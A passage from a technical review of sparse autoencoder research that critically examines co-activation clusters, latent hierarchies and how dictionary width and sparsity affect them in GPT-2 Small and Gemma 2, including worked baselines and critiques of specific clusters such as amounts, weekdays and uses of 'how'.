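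The arrows add no separate evidence of nesting either. $P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child})$ exceeds $P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent})$ for any overlapping pair in which the "parent" is more frequent, because the same shared count is divided by a smaller total. For example, if two latents are active on 1,000 and 900 documents and share 300, the conditional probabilities are 0.33 and 0.30. Both are above the threshold, so the second latent could become a child of the first even though two thirds of its documents are outside the parent. Nesting depends on how close $P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child})$ is to 1. *CFM* (2026), which builds concept hierarchies for a vision model from a weighted version of this probability, requires at least 0.75, a value chosen by inspecting the results for spurious children.

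A tree also can't always represent children that have several parents. If two parents share two children, the four links form a loop, and the tree has to leave one out. Later rounds may not recover that link, because O'Neill and colleagues remove parents before rebuilding the tree.

Latents with more than one parent seem to be common. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, built graphs from conditional probabilities on image embeddings and allowed several parents. After they removed links that merely skipped a generation, the graph for a TopK SAE had on average 3,011 edges among 2,120 latents. A tree could keep at most 2,119 of those edges, so it would lose about 30 percent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2b together with a graph of its latents. About 65 percent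 of the latents had no parent or child, and 24 percent of those with a parent had more than one.

Shen and colleagues also searched for parents in an ordinary SAE after training, using a more demanding procedure than a spanning tree. In their sample, 71.5 percent of the single-parent links still held on new data, but only 32.6 percent of the multi-parent links did. For their own SAE, the figures were 99.75 and 97 percent, though its training rewards the kind of link that the test measures.

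### When the parent has nothing to do with the child

Even a conditional probability of 1 doesn't guarantee a meaningful link between two latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent in an SAE for GPT-2 Small that fires on 20 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents fire only when it does, so its conditional probability given any of them is 1. Correcting for chance wouldn't exclude it, because that probability would be only 0.2 if the latents were independent. Another latent responds to time expressions such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children include one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent is only weakly active.

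Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition about directions:

$$S = \min\left(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\right).$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and $d_c^{*}$ is the direction of a linear classifier trained to separate the child's tokens from all others. The score is high only if both latents point towards the child's concept. It was high for two genuine time-related children and much lower for the political one. The score filters out accidental parents, but it doesn't show where the link comes from. It would be high if the model adds a general and a specific feature, and also if the SAE has split one specific feature into a shared part and a remainder.

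The opposite error also occurs. *A is for Absorption* showed that, under a sparsity penalty, a child can take over its parent's content and leave the parent inactive. This lowers the conditional probability for a pair that really is nested. Grandien and colleagues found a milder form, in which both latents fire but the parent's activation weakens as the child's gets stronger. Binary co-activation data don't capture this weakening because they record only whether each latent fires.

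### Are families built from separate features?

Unlike in feature splitting, the parent and children in a family belong to the same dictionary, but researchers have used both families and splitting as evidence of hierarchy. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) treats splitting as direct evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The evidence from the astrophysics dictionaries is mixed. All three have a latent for periodicity, and the largest adds narrower ones, such as quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of active galaxy). But when O'Neill and colleagues traced "Luminous Blue Variables", a class of star, to the largest dictionary, the matches included a cosmological model and a class of galaxies. The three topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations (LBV, LTB and LBG).

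O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether families are fragments of a single feature with several dimensions. They removed every latent outside a family, decoded the rest, and plotted the results along their main directions of variation. They saw straight lines of points and concluded that families don't represent curved or irreducible multi-dimensional features. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a document that activates only one latent in the family always decodes to a point on the straight line along that latent's direction, whatever the shape of the original feature.

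They used search to test what happens when all latents in a family change together. They edited the embeddings of search queries and asked a language model which topic had become more or less prominent in the results. Editing single latents worked better than having a language model rewrite the query. Editing whole families worked better than rewriting only when they reduced the family's activations. They suggest that emphasising a general topic doesn't require activating all its narrow subtopics, which makes sense if few papers involve all the children at once.

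In Shen and colleagues' Gemma SAE, a nested latent for appellants in lawsuits comes close to being a composed one. Its three parents respond to appellate language, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to litigation. All three are active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens, and the child is active on 442 of the 448 tokens where they are all active, so it behaves almost exactly like an "and" of its parents. Pairwise statistics would miss this pattern altogether, because the child is active on at most 38 percent of any single parent's tokens. However, a weighted sum of the parents' contributions reproduces only about 55 percent of the child's contribution, measured by squared error. The model may have a separate appellant feature, or the SAE may have given a frequent combination its own latent.

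## How clusters change with dictionary width and sparsity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2

If an SAE gives frequent combinations of features their own latents, a wider SAE should do so more often, and groups of co-active latents should shrink or disappear. Clarke and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 by comparing seven SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152, and Gemma Scope SAEs of several widths and sparsities for Gemma 2 2B. Clusters were smaller and less common in the wider dictionaries. That fits the prediction, but some of the decline would appear even if all latents activated independently.

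### From activations to clusters

The researchers recorded which latents were active in batches of 4,096 tokens. The co-activation matrix they show for the narrowest dictionary covers 500 batches, or 2,048,000 tokens.

For GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as active only above a strength of 1.5, which left about 30 active latents per token in the wider dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs at the same layer and widths and reports L0 without this cutoff as 35.2 at width 768 and between 39.5 and 43.9 at the other widths. If both studies used the same dictionaries, which is likely because Bloom worked on both, the cutoff removes almost a third of firings in the wider ones. A latent that adds only a small correction to another latent would then lose many of its co-activations.

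With raw co-activation counts, the few latents that fire on a large share of tokens would become hubs. Clarke and colleagues found that the latents with the most edges pointed in directions similar to GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence. Such latents can be meaningful. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classifies some very frequent latents as tracking sentences or paragraphs. They are still unhelpful as hubs, so Clarke and colleagues replaced the counts with Jaccard scores. A latent that fires on half of all tokens can't have a Jaccard score above 0.002 with one that fires on a thousandth of them.

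The graph still had a very large number of weak edges, so the researchers used binary search to find a threshold for removing them. At each step, they dropped every edge below a candidate threshold and measured the largest connected component. If it had more than 200 latents, they raised the threshold; otherwise, they lowered it. The remaining components with two or more latents are the clusters, and Clarke and colleagues call the other latents isolated latents.

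The Gemma counts also exclude all special tokens, such as the beginning-of-sequence token. Many Gemma latents fire on that token, so they co-activate in every sequence regardless of what else they respond to, and these overlaps pushed the edge threshold very high. The GPT-2 SAEs didn't have this problem because their training data omitted the token.

### Smaller and fewer clusters

Most latents were isolated. Co-activation rates varied more than independence predicts, with many pairs firing together less often than expected and some more often. The co-activation rate fell with every increase in width, and pairs above the expected rate became less common. Mean cluster size also fell, most clearly when isolated latents were excluded. The share of latents in any cluster fell, then levelled off. In Gemma, clusters also shrank as L0 decreased.

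Another of their measurements suggests that these clusters involve little of the activity on a token. They recalculated L0 by counting each cluster as a single unit, active whenever any of its members was. The result would be much lower than the original L0 if tokens typically activated several members of the same cluster. In Gemma, it closely matched the L0 of the individual latents, so nearly all the latents active on a typical token must be isolated or the only active member of their cluster.

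Clarke and colleagues suggest that finer-grained latents can fire more independently. In the abstract of the October 2024 talk *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke attributes the decline in co-activation to feature splitting and adds that latents fire together more than chance predicts even in large SAEs.

### How much of the decline is arithmetic

Suppose 30 latents are active per token at every dictionary width, and all latents fire equally often. The figures below are calculated from these simplifying assumptions, not measured, and show how fast the baseline changes with width. The shared-token column uses a sample of 2,048,000 tokens, and the last column shows the share of the dictionary that a component of 200 latents would make up.

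| Width | Expected joint rate | Expected shared tokens per pair | Jaccard score by chance | 200 latents as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0015 | 3,125 | 0.020 | 26% |
| 1,536 | 0.00038 | 781 | 0.0099 | 13% |
| 3,072 | 0.000095 | 195 | 0.0049 | 6.5% |
| 6,144 | 0.000024 | 49 | 0.0024 | 3.3% |
| 12,288 | 0.0000060 | 12 | 0.0012 | 1.6% |
| 24,576 | 0.0000015 | 3.1 | 0.0006 | 0.8% |
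| 49,152 | 0.00000037 | 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |

At a fixed L0, each doubling of width halves the firing rate and so divides the expected joint rate by four. The expected joint rate falls by a factor of 4,096 between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. The factor is about 2,800 with the L0 values that Leask and colleagues list, which are a little lower at width 768.

When the number of active latents per token is fixed, the average co-activation rate over all pairs must fall as the dictionary widens, even if the latents are related. A token with 30 active latents contributes 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 co-active pairs. A dictionary of 768 latents has about 295,000 possible pairs, and one of 49,152 has about 1.2 billion, so the average rate per pair is about 4,100 times lower in the wider dictionary. The monotonic fall that Clarke and colleagues report is therefore not, by itself, evidence that latents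 become more independent.

Clarke and colleagues partly control for this by plotting the observed co-activation rates at each width beside the product of the two latents' firing rates. Both fall as the dictionary gets wider. How far individual pairs depart from that product can reveal a change in structure, and the paper reports fewer pairs above it in wider dictionaries.

Small counts make this comparison less reliable for wide dictionaries. About half of the unrelated latent pairs expected to share 3,125 tokens will exceed that count, but only about one in ten of those expected to share 0.1 will, because a pair must share at least one token to exceed 0.1. Wide dictionaries contain many pairs with such low expected counts, since their latents are rarer on average and some hardly fire. The share of pairs above chance can therefore fall even if the relationships between latents stay the same.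 Clarke and colleagues note that observed counts are always whole numbers and that nearly dead latents distort the plots for large SAEs, but they don't report a correction.

Pairs that co-occur less often than chance have a similar problem. At width 49,152, two unrelated latents of average frequency have a 47 percent chance of sharing no token in this sample, so a count of zero is almost no evidence of mutual exclusion. About 4 percent of such pairs, or about 50 million, would share three or more tokens by chance, which is nearly four times the expected count or more. The departures from chance are much more convincing up to a width of about 6,000, where typical pairs have expected counts of 49 or higher. Reaching an expected count of 50 at width 49,152 would take about 134 million tokens.

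Dividing by the expected rate doesn't make widths comparable either. Two latents that always fire together have a ratio of 1 over their firing rate, which is 26 at width 768 and 1,638 at width 49,152. A ratio of 20 is therefore close to complete overlap in the narrow dictionary but a weak association in the wide one. With Jaccard, a pair that always fires together scores 1 at any width. Its chance value falls by a factor of about 65 between these two widths, but it is low everywhere in the table.

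### How the limit of 200 affects cluster size

Clarke and colleagues compare pair rates with an independence baseline, but they report no baseline for cluster size. The edge threshold found by the search also differs for each dictionary.

The limit of 200 latents per component is much looser for a small dictionary. One component can hold a quarter of all latents at width 768, but only 0.4 percent at width 49,152. If edges joined latents at random, a giant component would form once latents had more than about one neighbour each on average. A search that adds edges until the largest component reaches about 200 latents could go past this point in a graph of 768 nodes, because a giant component holding a quarter of the nodes is still within the limit. In a graph of 49,152 nodes, it would have to stop earlier, at about 0.9 neighbours per node.

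By a rough calculation, clusters of two or more nodes would then average about six members in the small graph and about four in the large one. The share of nodes that belong to such a cluster would fall from about two thirds to under 60 percent. Both changes are in the same direction as those Clarke and colleagues report, even though neither graph has any structure.

Most latents in real co-activation graphs have no edges, whereas most nodes in these random graphs have at least one. The limit could explain some of the shrinkage, but not why clusters exist. One way to check is to shuffle each latent's activations across tokens and run the same search at every width. Another is to let the limit grow with the dictionary, reaching 12,800 for the widest, or to set the edge threshold by the same statistical standard at each width.

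Jaccard scores are also biased downward when latents split. Suppose one latent fires on every weekday name and seven others fire on one day each, all equally often. Each day latent has a Jaccard score of 1/7, or 0.14, with the general latent. If a wider dictionary keeps the general latent but splits each day latent evenly into one for the form with a leading space and one for the form without, the scores drop to 1/14, or 0.07. With an edge threshold of 0.1, the graph would change from a hub with seven spokes to fifteen isolated latents, even though every narrow latent still fires only when the general one does.

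### What happens to a pair in a wider dictionary

Following latents from one dictionary to the next gives better evidence that some of the decline is real. Leask and colleagues did this with eight GPT-2 Small SAEs at layer 8, using "stitching", which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one or swaps them in. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel, and adding it tended to improve the reconstruction. If the similarity was higher, they treated the latent as a new version of one or more latents already in the smaller SAE and swapped it in for them.

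Adding novel latents raised L0, the number of latents active on each token. Swapping almost always lowered it, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. The roughly constant L0 across widths therefore combines two opposite changes. We would expect the decrease from swapping if the larger dictionary replaced groups of co-active latents with single ones.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this by extending the red-circle example to three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents for these, while a larger one can have nine, one per combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coloured shapes appear on 1 percent of tokens and all nine kinds are equally common. In the small SAE, the blue and square latents each fire on 0.33 percent of tokens and fire together on 0.11 percent, which is 100 times the rate expected if they fired independently.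 In the large SAE, no two of the nine latents ever fire together, so the cluster of six becomes nine isolated latents even though the model is unchanged.

Some latents in the larger GPT-2 SAEs fit this account. They have high cosine similarity to several latents in the smaller SAE, and Leask and colleagues read them as compositions that make the code sparser without adding information. Similar directions don't prove that the model itself adds the parts together, but composition is a possible mechanism by which clusters would disappear regardless of the edge threshold.

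Individual dictionaries also differ for reasons unrelated to width. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94 percent of latents had a close counterpart. The other 6 percent matter because a small cluster can disappear if a single latent is missing, and the width sweep has only one GPT-2 dictionary at each width.

Clarke and colleagues also expect the effect of dictionary width to depend on the kind of cluster. Clusters that arise because a small SAE has only general latents should disappear once a wider SAE has latents for specific combinations. Clusters that form on ambiguous words, such as "how", might grow, because a wider SAE could have a latent for each meaning and several would still need to fire when the meaning is unclear. An average over all clusters could hide these opposite trends, so following the same words and phrases through all seven dictionaries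 would be more informative.

### Sparser codes at the same width

The L0 result for Gemma avoids one of these problems because the dictionary width is fixed. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for layer 12 with about 16,000 latents each and average L0s from 22 to 445. A component of 200 latents is always 1.2 percent of the dictionary, so a random graph built under that limit would have clusters of the same size at every L0. This makes the shrinkage at low L0 harder to dismiss as an artifact of the search.

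The chance baseline still changes a lot with sparsity. A token with 445 active latents has almost 99,000 co-active pairs, while a token with 22 has 231. If all latents fire equally often, the Jaccard similarity expected by chance falls from 0.014 to 0.0007. Latents that rarely or never fire could also lower the mean when it includes isolated latents, so the comparison that excludes isolated latents is more useful.

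Clarke and colleagues suspect that sparser SAEs are less compositional, partly because a cluster for expressions of quantity separates into more distinct categories at an L0 of 22. The training objective would directly cause this, because an SAE that uses only 22 latents per token gains more from replacing a frequent pair with a single latent than one that uses 445.

The other possibility is that a high L0 creates the larger clusters by letting extra latents fire weakly on features that one latent could represent. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features, so which explanation is more plausible depends on whether the L0 suits the layer. If an L0 of 22 is too low for layer 12, the small clusters there reflect the sparsity constraint more than how the model represents quantities. If 445 is too high, some of the large clusters could come from the extra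 latents. A cluster that keeps its shape across several values of L0 would therefore be better evidence of the model's representations than one that appears at a single value.

### Wider dictionaries and other architectures

Nobody seems to have published a newer sweep of co-activation across widths, although suitable dictionaries exist. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, evaluates Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B. Counting co-activations in the largest dictionaries would require a lot of data. With a million latents and 80 active per token, it would take about 515 million tokens for two average latents to activate together on three of them by chance.

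Later studies each measure only one width, and their methods differ. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* uses a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 27B and looks for links between latents that remain after controlling for other latents. It repeats the analysis on 30 samples and on shuffled activations. In the real data, 57,047 links appeared in at least two samples, compared with 1,981 expected from the shuffled data. Statistical structure is clearly still present at this width, though there is less than one link for every two latents. Results from a single dictionary can't show how this structure changes with width.

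*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) builds Jaccard graphs from Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents. It counts co-activation by sentence in a biology textbook, after removing latents that are too general or unrelated to biology. It keeps each latent's strongest neighbours instead of applying a global threshold, and the resulting graph places material from the same chapter close together. Keeping the strongest neighbours works well for mapping a subject, but it can't show whether latents become more independent, because a latent with only weak associations can still get edges.

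*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds groups of co-active latents in SAEs that give each latent its own timescale, so that some stay active over long stretches of text. In the SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, latents group by topic. In the SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the latents that usually fire with a given latent were more active when a new document continued the previous subject than when it changed the subject. Randomly chosen latents with matched properties showed no such difference. Latents that persist through a document have more opportunity to overlap, so their groups are not directly comparable with clusters from single tokens.

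A measure that needs no edge threshold would make comparisons between dictionaries easier. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the effective rank of the co-activation matrix $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ holds the activation strengths:

$$\mathrm{Erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \tilde{\lambda}_i \log \tilde{\lambda}_i\right).$$

The $\tilde{\lambda}_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. If four latents fire equally often and with equal strength, the effective rank is 4 when they never fire together and 2 when they fire only as two fixed pairs. The study uses this measure to compare types of SAE. A comparison across widths would need a baseline, since a larger dictionary can reach a higher rank simply by having more latents. The rank of a shuffled copy of the same activations could serve as that baseline.

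## Four small clusters read as subspaces: amounts, web addresses, weekdays and the word "how"

Clarke and colleagues also examined individual clusters and the text that activates them, since an average over thousands of clusters can't show what the latents in any one of them do together. Most of their argument about composition rests on a few of these examples. In Gemma 2 2B, one cluster distinguishes amounts such as "some of" and "most of". In GPT-2 Small, one cluster tracks position in a web address, one separates weekdays with and without a leading space, and one fires on different uses of "how".

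### How to read a cluster

The method has four steps:

1. Search a body of text for tokens that activate latents in the cluster.
2. Record how strongly each of the cluster's latents fires on each token, and ignore all other latents. With five latents, every token becomes a list of five numbers.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these lists vary most, and plot the tokens along two or three of them.
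4. Colour the points by a property of the text, such as the words around the token, and check whether each region of the plot has one colour.

If $a_t$ is the list for token $t$ and $\bar{a}$ is the average over $n$ tokens, the plotted directions are eigenvectors of

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(a_t - \bar{a})^\top,$$

usually those with the largest eigenvalues. Clarke and colleagues describe the result as a map of a subspace.

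Some of the pattern on such a map comes from the method. Tokens that activate only one latent fall on a straight line, as in the plots of feature families, so the map has an arm for each latent. The tips of the arms add little to what we could learn from each latent alone. The space between the arms is more informative, because tokens land there only when several latents fire.

Distances on the map can also be misleading because the lists leave out the latents' decoder directions. Suppose one token activates only latent A and another activates only latent B, both at a strength of 10. Their lists are $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1, apart. If the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vectors that the latents add to the reconstruction are only $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3, apart. Two near-duplicates from a split feature can therefore be as far apart on the map as two unrelated latents. O'Neill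 and colleagues avoided this problem with their feature families by decoding the latents before plotting them.

### From "one of" to "all of"

Cluster 4740 belongs to the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Clarke and colleagues describe four of its latents, which fire on the token "of" in phrases about amounts. In the table, "n" stands for a group of known size.

| Phrase | "One of" (12257) | "One of n" (5004) | "Some of" (15441) | "All of" (12649) |
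|---|---|---|---|---|
| "one of our most popular packages" | active | | | |
| "one of five members" | active | active | | |
| "some of the youngsters" | active | | active | |
| "many of" | active | | stronger | weaker |
| "almost all of" | active | | weaker | stronger |
| "all of them" | active | | | active |
| "each of the four datasets" | active | active | | active |

Latent 12257 is the hub and fires in every row. The other three are spokes, and a reader could guess what their combinations mean from the parts. "One of n" and "all of" together cover phrases such as "both of" and "each of". "Some of" and "all of" together give "most of", and their relative strengths seem to indicate the amount. The meaning shifts fairly smoothly from smaller amounts, such as "many of", when "some of" is stronger, to larger ones, such as "almost all of", when "all of" is stronger. Layer 18 has a cluster with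 similar categories.

Clarke and colleagues describe the hub, latent 12257, as responding strictly to "one of", but it also fires on "some of" and "all of". It may respond to "of" after any word for an amount, and seem specific to "one of" only because no spoke fires with it there.

The label "one of n" has a different problem. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at "of" in "one of five members" can't depend on "five". The latent must be responding to earlier words or to the model's prediction that a number will follow. Clarke and colleagues grouped phrases by searching the surrounding text for certain words. They counted a phrase with "one of" as "one of n" if a number word, an ordinal such as "first", or a word such as "these" or "least" appeared anywhere in the context, so "one of our first customers" would qualify. They say the boundary between "one of" and "one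 of n" is the least clear on the map, and that their labels may be part of the reason.

The published search rules are also too coarse to check the claim about relative strength. They group "many of" with "most of", "almost all of" and "nearly all of", which mixes smaller amounts with larger ones. They group "neither of" with "both of" and "each of", although it means none of the group. Because "almost all of" contains "all of", a latent that responds to the word "all" would fire strongly there even if it had nothing to do with amounts in general. Phrases such as "half of" and "the bulk of" would be a fairer test, because they express amounts without using words from the latents' labels.

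Even if the strengths do track amounts, composition isn't the only explanation. Suppose the model represents amount as a single quantity $t$, which moves the activation along a straight line from a direction $u$ for "some" to a direction $v$ for "all":

$$x = (1 - t)\,u + t\,v.$$

An SAE with one latent for each end would give the two latents strengths of $1 - t$ and $t$, so the "some of" latent would weaken as the "all of" latent strengthened, as it does on the map. But the model would have a single feature for amount, which the SAE had split between two latents.

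The activation vectors are identical in both cases, so no statistic from this layer can separate them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that the answer depends on how later layers use the activation. If later layers respond only to the overall amount, "some" and "all" are not separate parts in the model's computation.

### The same amounts in a sparser code

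The SAE behind cluster 4740 has an average L0 of 80.47, according to its page on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). The amounts cluster at an L0 of 22 has five latents and comes from an SAE of the same width at the same layer. Its categories are more distinct, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign of a less compositional code.

The model is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the SAEs. On "most of", the hub and two spokes take up 4 percent of the active latents at an L0 of 80 but would take up 14 percent at an L0 of 22, which strengthens the incentive to merge them into one latent. A group of latents for amounts appears at both settings, which is evidence that such a group exists. The comparison is weaker evidence that the model builds "most of" out of "some" and "all", because the mixing depends on how many latents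 the SAE can use.

The comparison doesn't refute composition either, because a very sparse SAE could miss a combination that the model uses. Both L0s are well below the 200 or more that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for this layer, though that estimate comes from a different set of SAEs.

A low L0 could also make the categories look more distinct than they are in the model. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that when L0 is too low, latents pick up negative components of features that rarely occur with the ones they track. A "some of" latent with a negative component of "all of" would probably fire less on "most of", regardless of how the model represents amounts. Gemma Scope's SAEs with higher L0s would be more useful for comparison than the one with an L0 of 22.

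### Position in a web address

Cluster 125 comes from a GPT-2 Small SAE at layer 8 with 24,576 latents. The cluster's five latents fire mostly on one- or two-character tokens inside the strings of letters and digits that end short social media links. Clarke and colleagues measured how far each single-character token was from the start of its string. On the map, these tokens are ordered by distance, from 0 to 10, and different latents are active over different ranges of distance, except for one that fires mostly on lower-case letters.

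They see this as possible composition because five latents seem to separate about eleven positions. The on-off pattern alone probably can't separate that many. If the four position latents cover successive stretches and only neighbours overlap, there are four patterns with one active latent and three with two, for a total of seven. Activation strengths would have to distinguish the remaining positions.

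Clarke and colleagues propose training classifiers to measure how accurately the latents predict position in the string. If the cluster is compositional, they expect the classifiers to distinguish more positions than there are latents. But that result wouldn't be enough to show composition, because a single latent that weakened steadily along the string could also mark every position.

Splitting explains this cluster at least as well. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes how an SAE can cover a continuous curve with many latents, each for a short segment, even if the model's later layers divide the curve differently. It reports that SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer do this with the position embeddings. If neighbouring segments overlapped slightly, their latents would fire together and form a cluster. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that a larger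 SAE might have a separate latent for each position, and that the cluster may not reflect any composition in the model.

### The latent that marks a missing space

The weekday cluster, number 3240, has a much clearer structure, with the seven day latents as spokes and latent 8838, which marks the missing space, as the hub. A researcher who examined latents one at a time would mistake the hub for a second Tuesday latent, because forms of "Tuesday" activate it most. Only its co-activation with the other days reveals the connection with spaces.

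Layer 0 has similar hubs for other groups of words. One marks a missing space before the name of a month. Others distinguish "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, words ending in "-ist" from words ending in "-ism", and "German" from "Germans".

These hubs are narrower than the ones in a fully compositional code. Such a code would need 20 latents for the seven days and twelve months, one for each name and one for a missing space. A local code would need 38, one for each token. The SAE has separate hubs for days and months, which makes 21. Latent 8838 therefore stands for something like "weekday without a space" rather than "no space".

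The activation strengths suggest the same. In Clarke and colleagues' plots, the day latent is weaker on full names without a leading space than on full names with one, and the hub is about as strong as the day latent. If the hub added only the missing space, we would expect the day latent to keep its strength, so the hub probably supplies some of the weekday content too. That would explain why it resembles a Tuesday latent.

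The size of the dictionary is another reason for caution. At layer 0, an activation depends mostly on the current token, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An SAE with 24,576 latents can't have a separate latent for every token. That limit could lead it to use one latent for the weekdays without a leading space, regardless of how the model represents them.

The weekday cluster is unusually easy to check without an SAE, because GPT-2 stores a fixed embedding vector for each token. A researcher could subtract the embedding of "Friday" with a leading space from the embedding of "Friday" without one, then do the same for the other six days. If the seven differences are nearly equal, the model itself has a shared direction for the missing space. Repeating the subtraction for the names of the months would show whether that direction is specific to weekdays.

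### Several uses of "how"

Cluster 787 comes from the same GPT-2 SAE as the web address cluster, and its five latents fire mostly on "how". One fires when "how" expresses degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", two when it expresses manner, as in "how doctors can ethically use", and another when it introduces a question, as in "How did you guys meet?"

Clear examples of each use of "how" lie at the edges of the map. Between two edges, several latents are active at once, mainly the ones that dominate at those edges. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens when the use is ambiguous, and that the mixture may measure the model's uncertainty. One of their examples is "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement.

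Under ambiguity, the active latents represent alternatives, only one of which is right, whereas under composition they all describe the token correctly. For example, "Friday" can be both a weekday and a token without a leading space. The activations alone don't distinguish the two accounts, because the "some of" latent weakens as the "all of" latent strengthens, much as the degree latent weakens as the question latent strengthens. We interpret "most of" as composition because we know it expresses a definite amount, and "how" as ambiguity because we know it has several uses.

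Some mixtures may not involve ambiguity. The examples at the question end of the map include "How bad is his rampage" and "How important are early", which are questions about degree. If the degree latent also fires on these examples, both activations are correct.

A phrase may also be ambiguous for a person but not for the model, or the reverse. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at the word "how" can't depend on the words that follow. A person who finds "how I train you" unclear has read three more words. The model's prediction of the next word would be a better measure of its uncertainty. If the prediction splits probability between adjectives such as "difficult" and verbs such as "did", we could check whether the latents' activations split in the same proportions.

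### The number cluster without "one"

Clusters can also leave out latents that seem to belong. Cluster 1370, at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on the words "two" to "ten" but not on digits or on "one". The activation strengths of two latents vary with the size of the number, so activation strength can reflect a quantity without a clear compositional code.

To investigate the gap, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a single direction in the model's activations, to detect the number words from "one" to "ten". They then looked for latents with similar directions. The ten closest included latents from the cluster, but the closest was latent 9869, which responds most to "one". It rarely fires with the other number latents, so the clustering method hadn't excluded it by mistake. Clarke and colleagues suggest the cause may be feature absorption, in which a specific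 latent takes over content from a more general one.

The months cluster in GPT-2 has a similar gap. It contains latents for eleven months, but the SAE's latent for May is isolated.

Both gaps make sense because latents co-activate only when they fire on the same token. Latents specific to different words never do, so linking the words requires a latent that fires on more than one of them. If a single latent represents "one" well enough, no shared latent has to fire on it, and "one" is left out of the cluster. This could plausibly happen with common words that have several uses, such as "one" and "may". A cluster can therefore miss much of a concept, because it includes only the parts that the SAE represents with overlapping latents.

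### Choosing clusters by eye

Clarke and colleagues looked through maps of Gemma clusters with five to seven latents and selected cases they could interpret. They describe the wider search for compositional examples as qualitative and non-exhaustive, and they don't say how many maps they could not interpret. They report that Gemma's clusters were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's, and that the most active latents on a cluster's tokens were less likely to belong to the cluster. The Gemma maps therefore show only part of what the SAE represents on those tokens. The SAE also misses some information. Neuronpedia lists an explained variance of 0.75 for the dictionary that contains the amounts cluster.

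Another of their examples shows how easily a plausible label can be wrong. Cluster 4334, also at layer 12 of Gemma, fires on possessive endings. Clarke and colleagues interpret one latent as marking named people or groups, another generic people, and a third objects. But their examples of named people include "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals", and those of generic people include "Jones' portion of the case".

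Spelling fits these examples better than the labels do. All eight possessives in the "named" list end in an apostrophe and an "s", and all eight in the "generic" list end in just an apostrophe, as in "plaintiffs' burden". Sixteen examples are too few to confirm this, so the map should also be coloured by spelling before anyone relies on the labels.

Readable latents are weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with baselines that constrain the latents' directions or activation patterns to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. Running the cluster search on such a baseline would show how many readable maps to expect when part of the SAE is random.

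Most latents in these clusters also make sense on their own. A researcher who had never seen cluster 787 could still describe its degree and question latents correctly. The cluster changes the interpretation in only a few cases, such as the weekday hub and a cluster for ordinals at layer 21 of Gemma. Three latents in the ordinal cluster seem to respond to "first" when examined separately. Comparing them shows that one responds most strongly to "first", while the other two respond about equally to all ordinals.

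*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests composition more broadly by checking whether the whole set of active latents changes with meaning. In a toy model with synthetic inputs, latents combined as a compositional account predicts. In natural text, changes in the active set didn't match changes in meaning that people would recognise. The orderly mixtures in the amounts cluster may therefore be unusual.

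Clarke and colleagues didn't test how raising or removing latents changes the model's output, but their interpretations lead to clear predictions. If the latents in cluster 787 represent uses of "how", raising the question latent should make "did" or "do" more likely as the next word, and raising the degree latent should favour "difficult" or "much". If the weekday hub marks a missing space, adding its direction to "Friday" with a leading space should make GPT-2 continue as it does after "Friday" without one.

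## Toy models with known features: what the sparsity penalty does to co-activation

Nobody knows which features GPT-2 or Gemma uses, so researchers can't check the weekday or amounts clusters against them. With a toy model, a researcher invents the features, decides how often they appear together, and trains an SAE on the resulting data. Any mismatch between latents and features then comes from the SAE, its training or the invented data. The sparsity penalty is the main suspected cause, because it is lower for some ways of representing the same token than for others.

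### What it costs to activate two latents

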